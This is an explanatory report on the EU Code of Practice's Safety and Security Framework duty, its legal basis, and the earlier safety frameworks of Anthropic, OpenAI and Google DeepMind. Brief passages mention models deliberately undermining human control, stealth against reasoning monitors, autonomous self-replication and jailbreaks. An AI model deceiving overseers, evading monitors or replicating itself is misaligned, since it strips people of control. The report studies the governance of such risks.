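# The Safety and Security Framework duty under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

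## The duty in outline and its basis in the AI Act

A Safety and Security Framework is a document that sets out how a developer of highly capable AI models identifies, measures and controls their large-scale risks. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), published on 10 July 2025, commit to having one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, drafted by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, makes this the first of its ten commitments. A signatory creates a Framework, carries out the processes in it, updates it, and gives the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, access to the unredacted text. The Framework is meant to ensure that the risks from the company's models are "acceptable", by criteria the signatory writes itself.

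The Code is based on Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places legal obligations on every company that brings general-purpose AI models to the European market. The Code is one way for a company to show that it meets those obligations. It concerns the same companies, regulator and risks as the Act, but a company can decline to sign it without breaking the law. More than two dozen companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

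### Which models and which companies

The EU AI Act's Article 55, the main provision behind the Framework, applies to "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines most of the terms in that phrase.

A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, so the total measures how much computation went into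 training.

Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. A model can be classed as having systemic risk in two ways, which Steptoe also describes. First, its capabilities may match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. Second, the Commission may designate a model, even one below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's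 criteria for designation include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools.

The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not the company is based in the EU. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, which covers more than selling access to it. The European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also counts a model as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

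The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, but Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from "the development" of their models. It is therefore unclear from the definitions alone exactly how far Article 55 applies to a company that runs its strongest model in-house for months before selling it.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The powers therefore legally belong to the Commission, whichever of the two names an official document uses.

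### Four obligations, and no Framework among them

Under Article 55(1), the provider of a systemic-risk model must do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly) and a record of that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
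- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties add to those in *Article 53* (the European Commission's current consolidated text) for general-purpose models in general, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy.

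These four obligations do not require a document called a Framework, or a company-wide safety policy under any other name. The records they do require each concern a single model (the adversarial testing, the technical documentation) or a single event (the incident report). In principle, a provider could meet all four obligations with separate procedures for each model and no overarching document. The closest the Act comes is recital 114, which mentions risk-management policies as an example of how providers might continuously assess and mitigate risks. Recitals explain the provisions of an EU law but do not create obligations.

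The Framework is an addition by the Code to the Act's requirements. As its legal basis, Samwald and colleagues cite Articles 55(1) and 56(5) of the Act, together with recitals 110, 114 and 115. Article 55(1) supplies the substance, since a company has to organise its risk assessment somehow. Article 56(5), part of the article on codes of practice, instructs the AI Office to "aim to ensure" that participants in a code report to it regularly on how they implement their commitments and with what results. Because this provision concerns only reporting by companies that have joined a code, it better explains why signatories give the AI Office access to the Framework than why the Framework should exist.

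Article 56(2)(d) seems to be the stronger basis. Under that provision, a code should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", which is more or less what a Framework is. The drafters cite the provision elsewhere in the chapter, for the principle that measures should be proportionate to the risk, but not under Commitment 1. Even this provision is addressed to the AI Office and the AI Board (the body that represents the member states) and covers what a code should contain, not what providers must write.

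The Code also adds a test of acceptability to the Act's requirements. Article 55(1) obliges providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without defining how much mitigation is enough. Signatories of the Code agree to set written criteria for this in advance, and they must justify those criteria.

### The Framework, the Model Report and the other commitments

The Code has three chapters. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lays out, the chapters on transparency and copyright contain one commitment each. Those two chapters concern general-purpose models at large. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models, and its ten commitments are:

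1. a Safety and Security Framework;
2. identifying systemic risks;
3. analysing them, with model evaluations among other methods;
4. deciding whether they are acceptable;
5. safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests;
6. security mitigations, which protect the model against theft and unauthorised access;
7. a Safety and Security Model Report;
8. allocating responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
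9. reporting serious incidents;
10. further record-keeping and publication.

The Framework comes first because it outlines how the signatory will carry out most of the other commitments. Under Commitments 2 to 6, the signatory identifies a risk, analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds mitigations and repeats the process. The signatory must complete this process at least once before it places a model on the market.

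The Framework covers the company's processes for all its systemic-risk models, while a Model Report covers one model. People new to the Code tend to confuse them because both are safety documents that go to the AI Office. Suppose a company's Framework requires a set of automated tests each time training compute doubles, and bars the sale of any model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. The Model Report for a particular model would then record the test results, whether the model had reached that level, and the safeguards the company had put in place. The example is invented, but the Code does divide the content between the two documents in this way. A company that releases a new model every few months writes a new report each time and may leave its Framework unchanged. Because the Framework already exists when the report arrives,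 the AI Office can compare what the company did with what it had planned to do.

### What signing does in law

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they meet the four obligations until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Once there is one, providers can comply with that instead. A provider that stays out of the Code needs no Framework, but unless it complies with a harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

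Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance", but it gives a "presumption of conformity" only to those who follow harmonised standards, and only as far as a standard covers the obligation in question. In EU product law, this presumption means that the authorities take compliance as given unless they can show otherwise. Commentators sometimes say that the Code also carries the presumption, but the text does not support this.

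In recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, EU lawmakers state that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital then cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, evidently in error for Article 55(2).) A year earlier, Samwald and colleagues had similarly written in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". For now, providers cannot claim the presumption by complying with a harmonised standard either, since the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models in the months after the Code took effect.

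Signatories get a more modest but still useful benefit. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which it presented as more predictable and less of an administrative burden. A signatory therefore knows roughly what the regulator will look at, while a provider outside the Code has to build its own case for compliance. Whether a provider has signed does not settle whether it complies with the Act, and any fine would have to be based on the Act. A signatory with an excellent Framework could still breach Article 55, for instance by leaving its model badly protected against theft, and a company with no Framework could comply with it.

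Article 55(2) of the AI Act still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", but the Act no longer has a procedure for approving codes. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The 2026 amendment deleted that power. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It had already reached a favourable opinion on this Code on 1 August 2025, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Under Recital 41, providers should instead be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

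If the AI Office considers a code inadequate, the Commission may turn the details into law by setting common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55.

### When the obligations apply

The obligations in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the delayed powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them.

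Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), describes this date as when enforcement starts for existing models, while the Future of Life Institute describes it as the deadline for bringing them into compliance. The extra time probably matters little for the Framework, because the Framework covers the company's processes as a whole. A signatory that has released even one new systemic-risk model since August 2025 therefore needs a Framework now, even if it also offers older ones.

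The 2026 "delay" to the AI Act did not move these dates. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses of AI in areas such as recruitment and in certain regulated products. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, Article 113(b), which sets the August 2025 date, or Article 111(3), which gives older models their extra two years. As of early December 2026, the obligations have applied for sixteen months, the Commission has been able to enforce them for four, and providers of the older models have eight months left to comply.

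## Voluntary safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to July 2025

Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for almost two years when the Code appeared in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one in force and had already revised it at least once. No law required these documents, and each company could change its own. In all three, the company named in advance the AI capabilities it would consider dangerous, said it would test its models for them, and promised to have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying a model with those capabilities further.

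### Origins

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy in which a developer specifies how capable a model it can safely handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to release models or "scale" them (make them more capable) until the protections improve. METR thought a good policy also needed procedures for catching warning signs in time, a readiness to pause, and some way for outsiders to check that the company kept its word.

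METR illustrated this with a language model that could talk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, which otherwise takes expertise. The developer would need to stop all users from getting this help. It would also need to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without the developer's restrictions. The developer would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff, if it could not prevent misuse. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

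METR hoped that this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where dangerous capabilities appeared. Their accuracy was far from assured, and METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and saw them partly as practice for later regulation. In October 2023 METR reworded its page on the policies after readers worried that the page seemed to offer them as a substitute for regulation. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, an introductory explainer, lists critics' objections that such policies relieve the pressure for regulation and are more like promissory notes than policies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended them as "pauses done right".

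According to AISafety.info, Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, with four AI Safety Levels. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* then listed the approach first among nine recommended practices, under the name "Responsible Capability Scaling". Later in 2023, OpenAI adopted a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it scored each model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in several risk categories. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigations, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

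Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. The framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2024) called it exploratory, judged that existing models could not pose these risks, and aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

### The Seoul commitments

Four days later, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks of this kind before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. It also had to explain how the company had chosen these thresholds, how it would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model crossed one.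 In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and the commitments carried no penalties. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

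The deadline had some effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by March 2025, up from three at the time of the Seoul summit. Some companies published late or not at all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, at one point listed six companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

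METR first compared the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). For the 2025 edition, it checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements it had found in those three, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, a testing schedule and conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine. Only a plan for updating the policy appeared in all twelve, and just seven companies had set conditions for halting development. These counts are a rough guide, because a firm promise and a loose intention could both count as an element. METR also used the beta version of OpenAI's document, which OpenAI replaced a month later.

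### Risks and thresholds in mid-2025

The three documents in force when the Code appeared were version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
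|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | 14 May 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 4 February 2025 |
| Risks with thresholds | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; accelerated AI research; models undermining human control |
| Risks under study, without thresholds | Cyber operations | Five, including nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication | None listed |
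| When full testing was due | After a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of improvements | Before each release within the framework's scope | "Regularly" |
| Who made the final decision | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or a delegate; the board could reverse it | One or more internal councils |
| Who approved changes to the text | Board of directors | CEO or a delegate | Not stated |

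Each threshold in these documents described something a model could do, or help a person do. OpenAI set two for each risk. "High" meant that a model significantly increased the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" meant that the model created a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic numbered its thresholds, but the numbers did not always match those of the safeguards they required. CBRN-3 required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, while AI R&D-4, the lower threshold for automated AI research, required only the ASL-3 security safeguards.

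The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons all concerned a model that gave substantial help to someone with few resources or little training, but they measured that help against different baselines. Anthropic compared the model with what was online in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with working without generative AI. Fixing the baseline mattered because, if the companies had compared each new model only with the previous one, a series of small steps could have led to a very dangerous model without any single step seeming significant.

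The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research were further apart. Google DeepMind's lower threshold was a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's Critical level required either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's higher threshold, AI R&D-5, required two years' worth of growth in one year. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, which it rounded to a thousandfold.

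The consequences of reaching a threshold also differed. At its lower threshold, Google DeepMind recommended level 3 on the security scale of the research organisation RAND. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would require at least its own level-4 security, meant to keep out state-backed thieves, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had worked out its top level of safeguards in detail. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this point about OpenAI's Critical thresholds. Anthropic promised to describe its safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that needed them.

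Only Google DeepMind set thresholds for deceptive alignment, its term for models deliberately undermining human control. A model would reach the lower threshold when it understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that the company could no longer rule out such behaviour without extra measures. The remedy was an automated monitor that read the model's written reasoning. A model would reach the higher threshold when this monitoring was no longer enough, and the company left the remedy for that case to "future work".

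### One threshold from test to consequence

Anthropic had the most detailed procedure, and it gave the most detail for its CBRN-3 threshold. That threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background, such as an undergraduate degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

The process began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. If neither criterion applied, testing ended unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, asked for more.

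Otherwise a comprehensive assessment followed, ideally within about a month. Anthropic's testers used versions of the model without its safety training, because refusals could hide what the model could do. They also had to allow for the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could use. They assessed how much such an attacker could achieve with the model, given funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic kept its detailed list of worrying capabilities confidential, so outsiders could not tell exactly where the threshold was.

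To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below CBRN-3. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold, even without firm evidence, and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. To release the model, Anthropic then needed several layers of defence against misuse, and tests showing that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. To protect the weights, it needed security good enough to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It expected this security work to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Anthropic also had to run further tests to rule out CBRN-4, the level at which a model could substantially help a state weapons programme.

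If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If it could not, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps rarely, if ever.

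OpenAI tied its process to releases rather than to growth in capability. It ran automated tests with pre-set warning scores on every frontier model meant for external release, and on internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders, then judged whether the model had reached a threshold, and could ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. A model with High capability in biology needed safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needed them during development, even if OpenAI never planned to sell it.

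Google DeepMind set "alert thresholds" below the Critical Capability Levels to give early warning that a model might reach one before the next round of tests. An alert led to a response plan, which might include putting the model on hold. Before general release, one of the company's governance bodies had to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the company had reduced the risks to an appropriate level. "General release" excluded versions with significant restrictions on who could use them or how, so a limited preview did not need this approval. Google DeepMind also used softer language throughout than Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly wrote "will". It wrote that it "intended" to evaluate its models and that a response plan "may involve" a halt.

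### Who decided, and who could change the text

Each company made these decisions itself. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to show their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance, but they did not need the consent of either. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only made recommendations. The company's leadership appointed the group's members and could overrule the group or decide without it. A board committee oversaw the process, and the board could reverse a decision. At Google DeepMind, the response plan went to one or more of three councils, but the framework did not describe their powers or membership.

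The three companies gave outsiders a modest role. Anthropic promised that a third party would review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether its models were safe. It also promised to inform the US government if a model needed more than the basic safeguards. OpenAI said it would bring in outside testers when it thought a release warranted it and suitable testers were available. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. None of the three made specific commitments to a European regulator.

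Anthropic's framework was the hardest to change. The board had to approve amendments after consulting the Trust, and the company had to publish the new version before it took effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advised on changes and the leadership decided, as they did for releases. Google DeepMind said only that it would review its framework periodically and publish substantive revisions "as appropriate". None of the three companies needed outside approval to change its framework.

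### How the promises changed

Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because it kept a change log. Under its 2023 policy, a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" (roughly, copying itself and surviving without human help) would have triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned that threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing and preparation. Anthropic explained that the capability would not need ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had originally set. The same revision doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because teams had had too little time to improve their tests. It also replaced some exact testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, with general requirements.

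Version 2.1, in March 2025, added the CBRN-4 threshold and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic considered that commitment needlessly complex, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Six weeks later, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, and who were therefore best placed to steal them. Anthropic argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the model's refusals) than through theft. That argument is reasonable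 for biological weapons, but the change also made Anthropic's own standard easier to meet, and it needed only the approval of Anthropic's board.

OpenAI made more changes at once in version 2 of its framework. The beta version had relied on "post-mitigation" risk scores, which in practice meant rerunning the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI came to see this as flawed, and in version 2 it assessed the safeguards themselves. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in operations, and gave safety drills a lower priority. It also removed nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It made AI self-improvement, previously part of a broader "model autonomy" category, a tracked category of its own.

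Google DeepMind's revision mostly added material. Version 2.0 introduced recommended security levels and a section on deceptive alignment, and extended the safety-case procedure to every misuse threshold. It dropped autonomy as a separate domain, on the grounds that the new section covered most of the same risk.

Many of these changes were probably improvements, and the companies gave reasons for most of them. The field moved so fast that any policy from 2023 would have looked dated by 2025. But someone who had relied on a promise, such as the three-month testing interval, could do nothing when a company dropped it.

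### OpenAI and persuasion

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework removed persuasion from the tracked risks, which in the beta framework had also included cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. This change drew the most attention outside the field. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

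According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion because the framework dealt only with severe harm as OpenAI defined it, and persuasion did not fit that definition. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations. It added that many of the problems involved needed solutions at the level of society.

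The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier definition of "critical" persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for ordinary disinformation, where it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to one model. It is much weaker for a model that met the "critical" definition, which could presumably persuade people to do catastrophic things. No such model existed in April 2025, but OpenAI's framework also covered other capabilities that no model had yet reached. OpenAI could at least have moved persuasion to its new list of research categories, as it did with nuclear risks.

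After the change, none of the three companies had a threshold for persuasion. Anthropic had left it out because it considered the capability too poorly understood, and Google DeepMind had not included persuasion among its domains. Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

### Clauses on competitors

Each document also left room for the company to do less if its competitors did less. METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023, out of concern that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. Under METR's proposal, a company should first exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. If it then invoked the clause, it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe.

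Anthropic put its version in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Unlike METR's suggestion, the footnote placed the lobbying after the decision and allowed Anthropic to act before the competitor had crossed the threshold.

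OpenAI's clause was the strictest. It applied only once another developer had released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI had rigorously confirmed this. OpenAI could then adjust its own requirements if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it had to disclose the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI could also reach a similar result through its ordinary review process without announcing an adjustment, because the Safety Advisory Group considered the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judged whether safeguards were sufficient for any release.

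Google DeepMind wrote, without attaching conditions, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", which made the whole framework provisional. It could also revise a recommended security level if, for example, a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had caused no demonstrable severe harm.

These clauses have some justification, since withholding help with a weapon protects few people if anyone can already get the same help from a competitor's model. But every company can reason this way about the others, and OpenAI acknowledged the danger when it wrote of avoiding "a race to the bottom on safety". Its requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's would slow such a race but not stop it, since the competitor could lower its own safeguards again. In all three cases, the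 company that stood to gain from the exception also decided whether it applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) later devoted a separate appendix to competitors.

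## How the duty was drafted, September 2024 to August 2025

The AI Act required a code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the AI Office organised the drafting. It first held a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. On 30 September 2024 it opened a plenary with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen experts wrote the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on them. The AI Office chose the experts for their knowledge and independence, and they could have no financial interests in the outcome.

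Three of the working groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that would have to comply, starting on 23 October. Their list of meetings includes no such workshops for civil society, which took part through the working groups and written surveys.

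The drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had two to four weeks to respond to each, and sent 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

### From one paragraph to a commitment

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) introduced the Framework in a single paragraph, Measure 7, which committed signatories to adopt, implement and make available a document setting out their risk management policies. The chairs listed the Seoul commitments among their sources, and the influence shows in what a Framework had to include: a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" and the conditions under which the company would stop developing or deploying a model. The measures that followed contained these details, along with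 open questions such as how to define an adequate Framework.

Respondents found the scope and structure unclear. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs therefore gathered most of the content into one commitment with six measures and added an optional outline. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept this arrangement but changed much of the content, and the final text changed the content again.

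| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers must include | One that is intolerable without safeguards | One that is unacceptable, for each identified risk | One that is unacceptable, for each risk on a set list | One that the model has not reached |
| Forecast of when a model will | Trigger the company's risk indicators | Reach each tier not yet reached | Have the capabilities behind each such tier | Pass the highest tier reached so far |
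| Framework due | Updated as necessary before a training run | Before the final training run | At most four weeks after notification | At most four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release |
| Check that the Framework is adequate | Yearly | Every six months, or within four weeks of notification if sooner | Yearly or after a material change, plus a check for most new models | Yearly, or sooner if there are grounds for concern |
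| Check that the company followed it | Yearly | Six months after each release | Removed as a separate check | Part of the same assessment as adequacy |

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. Tying the Framework to this notification gave the AI Office a fixed date to check against. It also weakened the Framework's link to training, since the second draft would have required a Framework before the final training run began.

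### What the chairs softened or dropped

The chairs retreated most clearly on making companies' tiers comparable. In the second draft, they wanted tiers defined, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The AI Office could then have seen whether one company was routinely releasing models at a level of risk that another considered unacceptable. The chairs dropped the scale from the third draft because it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers in different ways, such as by capability or by expected harm. They could instead have resolved the contradiction by narrowing that freedom. The final text does narrow it somewhat, because signatories must now define tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add other measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already defined their tiers by capability, but their thresholds were still hard to compare.

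The last stage of drafting also removed the requirement to label a risk tier as unacceptable. A signatory must still explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is.

The final Code also requires less detail about safeguards in the Framework than the third draft did. The third draft would have required a company to describe its planned mitigations in as much detail as the science allowed, including the conditions in which they could foreseeably fail, and to say where no adequate mitigation existed yet. The company would also have had to set out the steps for halting a model and falling back on another. The final list of contents includes a "high-level description" of the mitigations for each tier but omits the other items. Commitment 4 still requires a company to withhold or withdraw a model where necessary, but the company does not have to write out the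 steps in its Framework. This matters most for the highest tiers, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had worked out its safeguards in detail by mid-2025.

Another proposal, in the third draft, would have given the AI Office early information about individual models. A company would have sent the Office an assessment within four weeks of notifying it of a new systemic-risk model, unless the model was a safe derivative of an existing one. The assessment would have covered the company's plans and forecasts for the model, and any risks that might arise during development, such as AI increasing researchers' productivity fivefold. If the risks were significant, the company would have updated the assessment at training milestones, though not more than once every twelve weeks. Commitment 1 of the final text contains nothing like this. This cut probably deprived the AI Office of more information than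 any other, because it concerned models that a company might use internally for months before release.

Other changes made the duty stricter. In the second and third drafts, the chairs had reassured companies that a state-of-the-art Framework need not be the most detailed, thorough or conservative one. The final text requires a Framework that is "at least state-of-the-art" and omits the reassurance. It also restores the check on whether a company has followed its own Framework, and adds a requirement to plan remedies if the company risks failing to do so in future. The final text doesn't explain why the check was restored, because it lacks the notes in which the chairs had explained their changes to the second and third drafts.

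### Sixteen commitments become ten

The third draft had sixteen commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. The chairs cut these to ten, mostly by merging them, and Commitment 1, on the Framework, absorbed more than any other. It took in the commitment on assessing risk throughout a model's life, now Measure 1.2, and the one on adequacy assessments, now part of Measure 1.3. The chairs also split the commitment on notifications. Its rule that the AI Office gets the unredacted Framework within five business days became Measure 1.4, and its rule on Model Reports moved to the commitment on those reports. Under the third draft, the AI Office would also have received each adequacy assessment within five business days, but Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates.

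The chairs merged public transparency with documentation to form Commitment 10, rather than making it part of Commitment 1. They had already weakened it by then. The first draft would have had signatories publish their Frameworks and model reports with some redactions, but the third would have had them publish information only "where necessary" to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Outside assessment became part of risk analysis, under Commitment 3. Whistleblower protection lost its separate commitment, though the recitals now mention whistleblower law in connection with Measure 8.3, on a company's risk culture.

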